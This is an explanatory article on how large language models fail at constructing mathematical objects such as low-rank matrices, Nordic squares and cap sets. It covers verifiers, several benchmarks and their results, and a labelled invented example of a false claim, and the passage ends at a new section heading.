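# How large language models fail when asked to construct mathematical objects

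## What a construction problem asks for and how an answer is checked

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. People use such models for mathematics, including construction problems, which ask for an explicit mathematical object that satisfies stated conditions. The object might be a graph without triangles, a matrix with certain properties, or a counterexample to a conjecture. The object a model submits is called its witness, and a program that tests the witness against the conditions is called a verifier.

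Models have found witnesses that mathematicians had sought for decades. They also fail at far easier tasks, and three kinds of failure recur: the answer makes false mathematical claims, repeats itself without making progress, or ends before giving the object.

### Making an object, naming a number, proving a theorem

A student can recite the theorem that every finite-dimensional vector space has a basis and still be unable to write down a basis for a particular one. Throughout mathematics, someone can recall a theorem or give a correct numerical answer without being able to construct the relevant object. The International Mathematics Competition for University Students, IMC (2012), asked for the smallest possible rank of an n by n matrix with zeros on the main diagonal and strictly positive numbers everywhere else. (The rank is the number of independent rows, meaning the fewest rows from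 which scaling and adding can produce all the others.) For n of 3 or more, the answer is 3. The rank cannot be smaller because the determinant of the top-left 3 by 3 corner is a sum of two products of positive entries, so it is not zero and the first three rows are independent. A full solution must also show that rank 3 can occur by producing a matrix, which a contestant who only guesses the number 3 has not done.

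A general proof can also show that an object exists without constructing it. *Construction-Verification* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the proof language Lean, gives the simple example of minimising the distance from the origin over the solid unit ball. Models writing Lean code often argue that the ball is compact, so a continuous function attains its minimum there, and therefore a minimiser exists. Every step is correct, but the proof never identifies the minimiser, which is the point (0, 0, 0).

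*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a construction problem as three parts, written (P, θ, V). P is a statement in ordinary language with symbols left open, such as "find an n by n matrix". θ is the list of values for those symbols, such as n = 10. V is a verification function that takes any candidate object and returns 1 if the object meets the conditions for that θ and 0 if it does not. A solution is any object on which V returns 1. There may be many solutions and all count equally, so a grader doesn't need an answer key.

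The MathConstruct benchmark contains 121 such problems from mathematics competitions. The model sees P with the values of θ filled in but never sees V. Keeping θ separate allows the same problem to be posed with n = 10 and again with n = 14. A general method gives the answer for both sizes directly, whereas a remembered answer for one size doesn't help with the other.

### A matrix of rank 3

The competition problem about rank became one of the 121, and it is small enough to work through in full. With n = 10, the task is to find a 10 by 10 matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers off it. Put (i − j)² in row i and column j:

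```
 0  1  4  9 16 25 36 49 64 81
 1  0  1  4  9 16 25 36 49 64
 4  1  0  1  4  9 16 25 36 49
 9  4  1  0  1  4  9 16 25 36
16  9  4  1  0  1  4  9 16 25
25 16  9  4  1  0  1  4  9 16
36 25 16  9  4  1  0  1  4  9
49 36 25 16  9  4  1  0  1  4
64 49 36 25 16  9  4  1  0  1
81 64 49 36 25 16  9  4  1  0
```

The diagonal is zero because i − j is zero there, and every other entry is the square of a nonzero integer. Expanding the square gives (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j². Each of the three terms is a function of i times a function of j, so it defines a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row, which means the matrix has rank one. The sum of three rank-one matrices has rank at most three.

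A reader can confirm this by hand. Every row above is a combination of the same three rows: the squares 1, 4, 9, …, 100, the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, 10, and a row of ones. For example, the fourth row is the squares, minus 8 times the numbers, plus 16 times the ones. This gives 1 − 8 + 16 = 9 in the first column and 100 − 80 + 16 = 36 in the last, matching the entries above.

The verifier of Balunović and colleagues checks the matrix without using this argument. It counts the rows and columns, checks that the diagonal entries are zero and the other ninety are positive, and then computes the rank with a standard numerical routine. It stops at the first failed test and returns a message such as "The rank is 10, which is greater than 3". For example, the matrix with entries |i − j|, without the square, has zeros on the diagonal and positive entries elsewhere, but it fails the last test because its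 rank is 10.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The paper's appendix lists a verifier for this problem that tests whether all hundred entries are positive, including those on the diagonal, so as printed it would reject every correct matrix. The formula in the main text excludes the diagonal, and the code that ran presumably did too, since the team tested its verifiers on its own solutions. After publication, the team dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers for five more.

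### Why finding can be hard when checking is easy

A few lines of code can check the matrix, but finding it takes an idea. Filling the ninety off-diagonal entries with random positive numbers gives a matrix of rank 10 with probability one. The 10 by 10 matrices of rank at most 3 form a set of dimension 51 in a space of dimension 100, so blind search does not find one. The solver has to realize that a formula in i and j can be zero when i = j, positive otherwise, and still be a sum of three products, each a function of i times a function of j.

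Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call this asymmetry the generator-verifier gap and built HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, around it. One of its problems is to construct three Latin squares of order 10, each orthogonal to the other two. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 by 10 array in which each of ten symbols occurs once in every row and every column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other yields each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. An answer can be checked by going through 60 rows and columns and three lists of 100 pairs, but Wang and colleagues list as open whether three such squares exist.

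Some searches succeed only after decades. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced an explicit counterexample in dimension three in July 2026. A computer algebra system can check such a counterexample by expanding the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and evaluating the map at two different points to confirm that it sends them to the same place.

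This doesn't establish a general rule that finding an answer is harder than checking one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a program can check quickly. Whether all of these problems can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open. In particular cases, finding an answer can also be as easy as checking one. The matrix problem is trivial when n = 2, for example, because no 2 by 2 matrix has rank above 2. MathConstruct generally leaves out such small cases.

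Checking is limited when a problem involves infinitely many objects. Seventeen MathConstruct problems originally asked for a proof that infinitely many objects of some kind exist, and the benchmark asks for a fixed number of examples instead. It does the same for problems that originally asked for all solutions. One problem, from the 2014 olympiad shortlist, requires 32 pairs of positive integers x < y for which the cube root of 7x² − 13xy + 7y² equals |x − y| + 1. The formulas x = n³ + 4n² + 3n − 1 and y = n³ + 5n² + 6n + 1 give a pair for every positive integer n. A program could verify this whole infinite family by expanding both sides of the equation as polynomials in n. The benchmark's verifier checks only the 32 pairs, so it cannot distinguish a solver who has the formulas from one who found enough pairs by other means.

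That escape depends on the condition being algebraic. Suppose the object is a computer program and the condition is that it eventually stops on every input. No verifier can judge every submission correctly, because of Rice's theorem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) states that no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. This means that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The submitter must therefore include a proof that the program meets the condition, and the verifier checks that proof.

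A milder gap appears when the verifier compares numbers, as in HorizonMath, which accepts a closed formula for an unknown constant if it agrees with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. Wang and colleagues treat a matching formula as a strong conjecture, which seems right, since two different constants can share 20 digits. A claim that no object of the requested kind exists, or that none is better than a given one, needs a proof, because it has no witness that a verifier of this sort could test.

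### One olympiad problem, two answers

A solution to the sixth problem of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad needs both a bound that no object can beat and an object that attains it. A Nordic square is an n by n board that contains each integer from 1 to n² exactly once. Two cells are neighbours if they share an edge, and a valley is a cell whose neighbours all hold larger numbers. An uphill path starts at a valley and moves from neighbour to neighbour through increasing numbers. A valley alone also counts as a path. The task is to find the smallest possible number of uphill paths in a Nordic square.

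Bajnok (2025), in *Report on the 63rd Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*, proves the bound in a paragraph. From the smaller of any two neighbouring cells, we can keep stepping to a smaller neighbour until none remains, which happens at a valley. Reversing these steps and then moving to the larger cell gives an uphill path that ends in that pair. The board has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbours, so it has at least that many paths of two or more cells. A valley alone is also a path, so the total is at least 2n(n − 1) + 1.

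To show that some board attains the bound, a solver must arrange the numbers so that there is only one valley and no pair of neighbours ends two different paths. Bajnok does it by marking some cells so that no two marked cells touch and the unmarked cells form a tree, meaning that exactly one route through unmarked cells joins any two of them. Put 1 in any unmarked cell, let the numbers grow outward along the tree, and give the largest numbers to the marked cells in any order. For n = 3, with the centre and the bottom right corner marked, one result is

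```
4 3 2
5 8 1
6 7 9
```

A verifier can count the paths in a single pass. It visits the cells in increasing order and gives each valley a count of 1 and every other cell the sum of the counts of its smaller neighbours. Here cells 1 to 7 get 1 each, cell 8 gets 4 and cell 9 gets 2, for a total of 13, which equals 2 · 3 · 2 + 1. The board that lists 1 to 9 row by row has 19 paths.

Omni-MATH, an older benchmark of olympiad problems, accepts the expression 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the correct answer, while MathConstruct requires the completed board. For n = 10, Omni-MATH's answer is just 181, but MathConstruct's is a placement of a hundred numbers that satisfies a condition on the whole board. Of the 589 contestants in 2022, 22 received full marks and 434 received zero, and the mean score was 0.68 out of 7. The scores cover both halves of the problem, so they don't show which half stopped people,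 but the pattern for marking a board of arbitrary size is much the longer part of Bajnok's solution.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, grade the proof and the witness separately. Half of their 100 olympiad combinatorics problems require both, with the witness in a prescribed format. A language model scores the proof against a rubric, and a Python program passes or fails the witness. If the witness fails, a high proof score is lowered. The team adopted this rule after reading persuasive proofs in which a model asserted that an object existed but never specified it.

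### How a model writes its answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are word pieces of a few characters each. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so its competence at a task is the probability that it succeeds under stated settings, tools and limits.

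A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before its final answer. The output budget is the maximum number of tokens the model may write, including the intermediate text. The matrix above takes up only a few hundred tokens, but the search for it may take up tens of thousands. Temperature and output budget differ a good deal between studies. Balunović and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, most of them with a budget of 16,000 tokens and OpenAI's o1 family with 32,000. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and budgets that varied by model, and Wang and colleagues gave open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 128,000 tokens.

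### What can come out of an attempt

If the model submits a valid object, the verifier returns 1. The model may instead submit an invalid object, which is complete and legible but breaks a condition, as the |i − j| matrix does.

The verifier can check an object only if it can be read from the model's answer. MathConstruct uses a separate program, a parser, to extract the witness from the model's text, and the parser reads only what is inside a box that the model must put around its answer. One of the most common errors Balunović and colleagues saw was an ellipsis, where a model wrote part of a list or matrix and put dots for the rest. A mathematician would often know what the dots stood for, but the parser returns an error message, and the model gets up to two more tries to correct the format. ComBench's verifiers also require a fixed format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a sound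 idea in the wrong notation fails.

An answer may also contain no object. The model may run out of budget mid-search or only sketch a method. Some answers claim that the problem has no solution, which Balunović and colleagues count as a separate class. In MathConstruct this claim is always false, because every problem had to come with a working solution.

A model abstains when it says explicitly that it has not solved the task. An abstention provides no object, but it makes no false claim. MathConstruct has no separate error class for abstention, so "I could not find one" would presumably be classed as "no solution", along with answers that stopped without giving an object.

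## How often constructions fail, by benchmark and by model

How often a model fails at constructions depends on when it was tested, what tools it had, and whether its object had to be as good as the best known or only valid. In 2025, the best of 14 models failed about two in five MathConstruct problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a valid object for all 69 problems in a much harder set, but on those with a published record, its objects reached on average only about three quarters of that record.

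### MathConstruct in 2025

Balunović and colleagues tested 14 models on 455 instances, made by varying the parameters of their 121 problems. Average accuracy is the share of a problem's instances that a model solves, averaged over all the problems. Robust accuracy is the share of problems for which the model solves every instance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, came first with 60.5% average and 41.3% robust accuracy, ahead of the same company's larger o1 with 44.9% and 24.8%. Models without training in long reasoning did far worse. GPT-4o averaged 3.9%, and the best of that group, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 12.9%. GPT-5, set to reason at length, has since surpassed these scores, averaging 82.0% in a result the team added in September 2025.

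The gap between average and robust accuracy may be the more lasting finding. A human solver with a general method should score nearly the same on both, and one of the paper's case studies suggests why models don't. The problem asks for finite sequences in which the entry at position j, counting from 0, is the number of times j occurs in the sequence. For example, (1, 2, 1, 0) contains one 0, two 1s, one 2 and no 3s. The model o1 recognised these as the "self-describing numbers" found in puzzle books, such as 1210 and 3211000, and listed ten of them correctly. It solved three of the four variations and failed the one that asked for 17. Exactly ten such sequences have only single-digit entries. The eleventh, (10, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), follows the same pattern, but nobody would write it as a number, and Balunović and colleagues suspect that the model had only seen the digit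 versions.

The team also sorted the errors of two models, o3-mini and QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model, into five classes:

- unparseable: the parser could not read the answer
- format: the answer ignored the formatting instructions
- no solution: the model gave no object
- reject: the model claimed that no such object exists
- incorrect: the object was readable but broke a condition

Many of o3-mini's first answers were unparseable. When shown the parser's error message, the model usually repaired its answer, and its accuracy rose by 15%. Both o3-mini and QwQ also often gave no answer at first, because they left out the required box or got stuck. A reminder prompted them to try again or make an educated guess. QwQ's answers were no more parseable after feedback. Claims that the problem had no solution made up 13% of its errors.

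Telling the model about its mathematical errors helps less. In a separate run, o3-mini also received the verifier's feedback, such as which condition its object violated. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.9%, so the model repaired about one in six of its remaining failures, which suggests that most of them were not slips it could fix once they were pointed out.

Access to code helped weaker models more. Balunović and colleagues let several of them run Python up to four times per problem, and most roughly doubled their accuracy, at about five times the cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 5% to 17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, at 20%, a third of o3-mini's accuracy without code. How the models used the code also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.9% of the problems when told to find the answer by brute force, and 18.2% when told to solve small cases by brute force, look for a pattern and extend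 it to the full problem.

In a last experiment, the team took ten problems on which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did reasonably well and varied the size of the object requested, posing each problem in 24 sizes from trivial to impractically large. Accuracy was nearly 100% on the smallest and fell steadily as the required answer grew longer. The team attributes the decline to the length of the text and the arithmetic on large numbers, both of which give the model more chances to make a mistake.

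### ComBench: a mark for the proof, a test for the witness

Unlike MathConstruct, ComBench (June 2026) can show whether a model that fails to produce an object has at least understood the mathematics, because it scores the two separately. Zhang and colleagues gave each of ten models four attempts at each of the benchmark's 100 problems. A language model marked every proof 0 (no progress), 1 (a little progress), 6 (nearly complete) or 7 (complete). Human reviewers rechecked 50 of these marks and agreed with 45, called four debatable and rejected one.

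GPT-5.5 came first with an average of 65.4% over all problems, or 75.3% if only the best of its four attempts counts. Google's Gemma 4 31B came last with an average of 16.8%. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models. The first column covers the 50 problems that need only a proof, and the other three cover the 50 that also need a witness.

| Model | Proof-only problems | Proofs on witness problems | Valid witnesses | Combined score |
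|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 64.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 24.9 | 40.5 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.1 | 20.9 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

Three models tie at 75.0% for valid witnesses, with 150 of 200 attempts each. One of them, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails GPT-5.5 by 19 points on the proof-only problems. If only the best of four attempts counts, Kimi leads on the witness problems, with 83.7% to GPT-5.5's 77.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving and constructing are distinct abilities, which is reasonable but not secure, since there are only 50 problems of each kind.

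For seven of the ten models in the table, the share of valid witnesses is higher than the proof score on the same problems. The two measures are not quite on the same scale, since a proof can earn partial credit and a witness cannot, but they give little support to the idea that models are better at proving than at constructing. The breakdown by topic is consistent with that idea, since "existence and construction" was the hardest of the five topics for each of the four strongest models.

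In the combined score, a proof keeps its mark if the witness is valid. If the witness fails, a complete proof drops from 7 to 6 and a nearly complete one from 6 to 1, while a 0 or a 1 stays the same. The larger drop for a nearly complete proof makes sense if the missing part is the object itself.

In one attempt at the Nordic square problem, GPT-5.5 proved the lower bound correctly and gave the same plan as Bajnok for reaching it. But it never specified which cells to mark, referring only to a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern". The proof got 6, the witness failed, and the final mark was 1. None of the 40 attempts at this problem, by any model, was what the paper calls a strict success, which presumably means a full proof with a valid witness.

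The rule lowered GPT-5.5's overall score only from 72.3% to 68.4%, even though a quarter of its witnesses failed. Many of the failed witnesses probably came with proofs that had already scored 0 or 1, so the rule could not lower their scores further.

Success also varied between repeated attempts. By the combined rule, GPT-5.5 solved 68% of the witness problems at least once in four tries, but only 42% all four times. The same model with the same settings therefore sometimes solved and sometimes failed roughly a quarter of the problems, so a single failed attempt at one of these is very weak evidence about the model's competence.

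Zhang and colleagues also recorded the main reason why each of the 2,945 proofs without full marks lost points. The figures cover flawed proofs on all 100 problems, but not failed witnesses.

| Main reason | Share of flawed proofs |
|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 41.2% |
| Wrong mathematical target | 20.0% |
| Format, or no mark possible | 11.0% |
| False lemma | 9.8% |
| Faulty induction | 6.9% |
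| Unjustified leap | 4.9% |
| Incomplete case analysis | 3.9% |
| Other | 2.4% |

A proof misses the core mechanism when it lacks the idea needed to solve the problem, such as the right invariant or the principle behind the construction. A wrong target means the model proved a different statement or optimised the wrong quantity. Most of the sample comes from weaker models, but GPT-5.5, a top model, shows the same pattern, with 85 of its 174 flawed proofs (49%) missing the core mechanism. The formatting row is less typical of models in general because 187 of its 324 cases came from one specialised model, SU-01.

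### The Endless Exam: valid objects that fall short of the record

A pass or a fail suits olympiad problems, where someone knows the answer. On an open problem the best possible object is unknown, and a valid one can be anything from trivial to a new record. Muhan Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, scores how good the object is. The benchmark has 14 families of problems, among them graphs, codes, colourings and arrangements of points, with 69 instances in all. Each instance has a reference value h, and an object of size or value a receives the relative quality

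```
r = a / h    if larger is better
r = h / a    if smaller is better
r = 0        if the object is invalid or missing
```

An r of 1 matches the reference, and r can exceed 1. The overall score is 100 times the average r. For 30 instances, the reference h is the best published object. For the other 39, it is the best object that Muhan Zhang's own algorithms produced. Mathematicians may have published better ones, so an r above 1 on these instances is not evidence of a discovery.

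One of the 30 problems is to construct a graph with as many vertices as possible, where each vertex has at most four neighbours and any two are at most five steps apart. From any vertex, one can reach at most 4 others in the first step, 12 more in the second, then 36, 108 and 324, so no such graph has more than 485 vertices. The published record is 364. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, submitted a valid graph with 203 vertices, for an r of 203/364 = 0.558. This is well short of the record, but more than three times the 61 vertices reached by the benchmark's own quick procedure, which takes the better of a simple construction and a ten-second search.

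In September 2026, Muhan Zhang tested nine models without tools, each at one or two settings of reasoning effort. Each run allowed one attempt per instance and an output budget of 128,000 tokens. The table shows each model at the setting where it scored highest.

| Model | Valid objects | Average r, 30 published records | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0.76 | 91.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 0.59 | 71.9 |
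| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 0.57 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 0.38 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62% | 0.31 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52% | 0.13 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 0.12 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% | 0.07 | 7.6 |

No model beat any of the 30 records, but Astra matched some. For example, it wrote out two orthogonal Latin squares of order 10, which is as many as anyone has found. Finding a third is the open HorizonMath problem described earlier. More effort did not always help. Fable 5.1 did much worse at the higher effort setting, where 32 of its 69 answers ran out of budget.

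A verifier that only passes or fails answers for validity can overstate how well a model did. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave valid answers to all four problems about Shannon codes, a family from information theory, but its codes averaged about 5% of the reference size. Scores can also understate a model's work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on one coding-theory problem because it wrote the rows of its answer as lists of numbers instead of the strings of digits the instructions asked for. Rewritten in the required form, the rows give a valid code of 19,683 words.

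Each model attempted each instance only once, so the table doesn't show how much a model's score would change on a second run. ComBench's gap between 68% and 42% suggests that individual results could change a good deal, though averages over 69 instances should change less.

### Larger objects

For four of the models, Muhan Zhang raised the size step by step, with two attempts at each size. These are GPT-6 Astra's average scores, from the smallest size to the largest:

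| Task | Sizes | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs with at most 3 neighbours per vertex | diameter 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.66, 0.30 |
| Points on a sphere at least 60° apart | dimension 8, 10, 13, 16 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.46, 0.53 |
| Colourings without x + y = z in one colour | 5, 6, 7, 8 colours | 0.86, 0.75, 0.71, 0.74 |
| Cap sets | dimension 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.88, 0.97 |
| Integers without three evenly spaced members | up to 300; 2,000; 8,000; 32,000 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.04, 1.00 |

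A graph's diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one vertex to another. The other three models fall behind sooner. On graphs of diameter 10, GPT-5.6 Luna averages 0.17, Qwen3.8-27B averages 0.09, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produces no valid graphs.

Larger objects are harder for models to construct in some problem families, but hardly so in others. Cap sets show why, since large ones can be built from smaller ones. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, counting modulo 3. In dimension 12, both of Astra's answers took a cap set of 112 vectors in dimension 6 and formed every combination of one vector for the first six entries and another for the last six, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 vectors. The result is always a cap set, because if three of the combined vectors add up to zero, so do their first halves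 and their last halves. Three vectors from a cap set can add up to zero only if they are all equal, so the three combined vectors must be equal too. The 12,544 vectors are 97% of the record for dimension 12, which is 12,928. The benchmark accepts answers in this compact form, so the model doesn't have to list thousands of vectors.

Large graphs cannot be built so easily from small cases, and scores on them fall sharply. In a smaller series of tests on graphs with at most four neighbours per vertex, with one attempt per size, Astra's r rose from 0.53 at diameter 5 to 0.98 at diameter 6, then fell to 0.15 at diameter 7. If difficulty simply grew with size, r would not peak at diameter 6. The record at that diameter is 745 vertices, and a well-known algebraic graph, the incidence graph of a generalised hexagon, meets the same conditions with 728, which would score 0.98. Astra most likely reproduced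 this graph and had nothing comparable to draw on for diameters 5 and 7. This suggests that scores fall at larger sizes mainly because fewer ready-made formulas are available. The cause is slightly different in MathConstruct, where the problems do have general solutions and longer answers simply gave more room for error.

### The same problems with code and the web

Muhan Zhang then gave three models a computer with four processor threads, web access and two hours per problem. Overall scores rose from 91.9 to 143.2 for GPT-6 Astra, from 34.9 to 119.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 69.8 to 180.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. Luna gave valid answers to 66 of the 69 problems, up from 47. Its objects also improved, with its average r rising from 0.50 to 1.32 on the 45 problems where its answers were valid both times. All three models now produced the 364-vertex graph.

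On the 30 published records, Astra matched 29 and Opus 5.5 and Luna matched 23 each, and again no model beat any of them. These matches are hard to interpret because a model may find a published construction on the web and adapt it. Finding a 364-vertex graph in the literature and writing it out correctly is a useful skill, but it is different from inventing the graph. The other 39 problems are perhaps more informative, since their references are not published objects that a model could look up. Astra and Opus 5.5 each beat the reference on 33 of these problems and Luna did on 25, though published work may well beat some of those references too.

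Opus 5.5's lead over Astra comes from eleven problems. Ten are about placing points so that no three form a small triangle, and one is about codes, where Opus found a code 27 times as large as the reference. On the remaining 58 problems, Astra is slightly ahead. Both models are still far from the proven upper bounds. Muhan Zhang measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the distance from the reference to the upper bound each model covers, and the averages are 6.3% for Astra and 7.5% for Opus 5.5. Those bounds may be impossible to reach, so the remaining distance may not all be the models' failure.

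### Problems that nobody had solved

In HorizonMath, Wang and colleagues included 103 open problems and, for calibration, ten with known solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum effort, did best of the models they ran, solving seven calibration problems and six open ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved five calibration problems and three open ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved three calibration problems and none of the open ones. Every model with reported averages used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 18,400 tokens when it was right and 39,900 when it was wrong.

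Four of the six new results are closed formulas for constants, and the other two are constructions. In one, the task is to position thin triangles with 128 given slopes so that they cover as little area as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro's list of 128 numbers gives an area of 0.1091, about 5% below the previous best of 0.1148, which came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated trial and scoring. In the other, GPT-5.4 Pro supplied a polynomial and two step functions that satisfy the conditions of a known theorem about Ramsey numbers, which lowered a constant in that theorem's bound from 3.7992 to 3.6961.

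Six out of 103 is a low rate, but these problems had resisted mathematicians, and in the summer of 2026 models settled several far more famous ones. They found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Disproving it requires arrangements of more and more points in which the number of such pairs keeps exceeding n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0. The blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes a machine-found counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck in algebraic geometry.

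Also in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) relays that an internal version of Astra found them for less than $2,000 each. Two are constructions in a broad sense. One is a group that is not sofic, which means, roughly, that permutations of finite sets cannot imitate it arbitrarily closely. The other concerns colouring the lines between N points with k colours. For every k there is a largest N for which some colouring has no single-coloured triangle, and the new result shows that this N grows faster than any exponential function of k.

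This triangle problem is closely related to a family of problems in the Endless Exam. Suppose the whole numbers are coloured so that x + y = z never holds for three numbers of one colour. If the points are numbered, the line between points i and j can be given the colour of their difference. A one-coloured triangle would then need three differences of the same colour, two of which add up to the third, and the colouring rules that out. In that family GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, reached 0.74 of the record for eight colours. The two results are compatible, because a construction that wins as the number of colours grows without limit may be no use at eight. The conditions also differed, since one result came from a single answer within a fixed budget and the other from an attempt on one famous problem for up to $2,000. The list of successes also omits the number of failed attempts.

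### Gowers on why counterexamples suit machines

Most of these famous results are counterexamples or examples. Timothy Gowers tries to explain why in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a blog post of 12 August 2026. He accepts that models can prove things, but claims that the strongest statements they have proved do not match the strongest ones they have disproved. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* sets out this claim at length. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, also writes that he did not necessarily expect to see the triangle result in his lifetime.

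His explanation starts from how mathematicians look for an example. He lists eight ways:

- try the standard examples
- assemble one from familiar pieces
- leave parts of it undefined and fill them in as the proof demands
- try to prove that no example exists and see what goes wrong
- guess, find the fault and guess again
- build it step by step
- pick one at random
- take a generic one

According to The Next Web, models have the wide knowledge and can make the many attempts that help with using standard examples, building step by step, choosing at random and using generic objects. Leaving parts open, trying to prove the opposite and repeatedly correcting a guess require a sense of whether an approach is worth pursuing. Gowers calls this sense a "nose" and thinks models lack it. One cause he suggests is that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models trained on them have few examples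 of people giving up on an idea, or of why they did. Another is that a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip.

His direct evidence is partly anecdotal, as he admits. When he works on open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reports that it has reduced the question to a narrower one, which seems less promising after it has happened five times in a row. The benchmarks add a little evidence. ComBench's most common proof error, the missing core mechanism, is the kind of failure he would predict. Wang and colleagues found that three open-weight models changed strategy more often on harder problems, and that the weakest model switched most. But they detected the switches by keywords, and the three models differ by only a few solved problems, so this is weak evidence.

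A simpler explanation than his is that some counterexamples are easy to check, which makes it practical to try a great many candidates. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes the Jacobian case as one where the check was quick and the hard part was finding the right candidate among a huge number. This can't explain every case, because some counterexamples are harder to check. The post about Grothendieck's question gives the length of that counterexample as a thousand lines, and of one to an Erdős problem as a million. Not every celebrated case is quite a refutation, either. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed all groups to be sofic, and would call the new group a first example.

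He has said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 one about cap sets would change his mind. That proof established a far lower upper limit on the size of these sets than anyone had proved before. A model could not have established this limit by constructing a larger cap set.

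## False mathematical claims inside a construction

A verifier tests the object a model submits and ignores the accompanying prose, which usually explains where the object comes from and why it meets the conditions. That prose can contain false claims, meaning statements that are untrue or that cite a result that does not exist. Some false claims lead to an invalid object, but when the object is valid despite them, the verifier returns 1 and the errors go undetected.

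### A mistake in the matrix problem

The following answer is an invented example. The task is again to construct a 10 by 10 matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers elsewhere.

> Put i − j in row i and column j. This matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices, so its rank is 2. Changing the signs of entries does not affect the rank, so we may replace i − j by |i − j|. The new matrix has zeros on the diagonal, positive entries elsewhere, and rank 2.

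The first two sentences are true. The third is false. Changing the sign of a whole row or column preserves the rank, which may be why the step sounds right, but here the signs change only above the diagonal. The top left corner is enough to refute the answer:

```
0 1 2 3
1 0 1 2
2 1 0 1
3 2 1 0
```

Subtracting each row from the next, then doing the same among the last three rows, leaves the determinant unchanged and gives the rows (0, 1, 2, 3), (1, −1, −1, −1), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The determinant is 2 · 2 · (−3) = −12, which is nonzero, so the corner has rank 4 and the full matrix has rank at least 4.

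In this answer, the model builds the object from a false premise. The false claim could instead have been about a property of the object, if the model had picked |i − j| without giving a reason and asserted that the rank is at most 3. It could also have been a false citation, if the model had credited the low rank to a theorem that nobody has proved. The verifier returns 0 in all three cases because the object is the same.

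Now suppose the model submits the correct matrix, with entries (i − j)², and adds a remark about its rank. The verifier's result no longer depends on whether the remark is true:

| Matrix | Claim in the answer | Status of the claim | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared | Its rank is at most 3 | False | 0 |
| Squared | Its rank is at most 3 (no reason given) | True but unproved | 1 |
| Squared | Every symmetric matrix with constant diagonals and a zero main diagonal has rank at most 3 | False | 1 |
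| Squared | No matrix that meets the conditions has rank 2 (no reason given) | True but unproved | 1 |

The unsquared matrix is a counterexample to the claim in the third row, but the verifier doesn't check that claim. It detects a false claim only when the submitted object breaks one of the conditions. A missing proof matters less in the second row, because the program computes the rank itself, though only for n = 10. The claim in the last row is about all the other matrices, so it needs the determinant argument given earlier.

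### False premises in the first batch of First Proof

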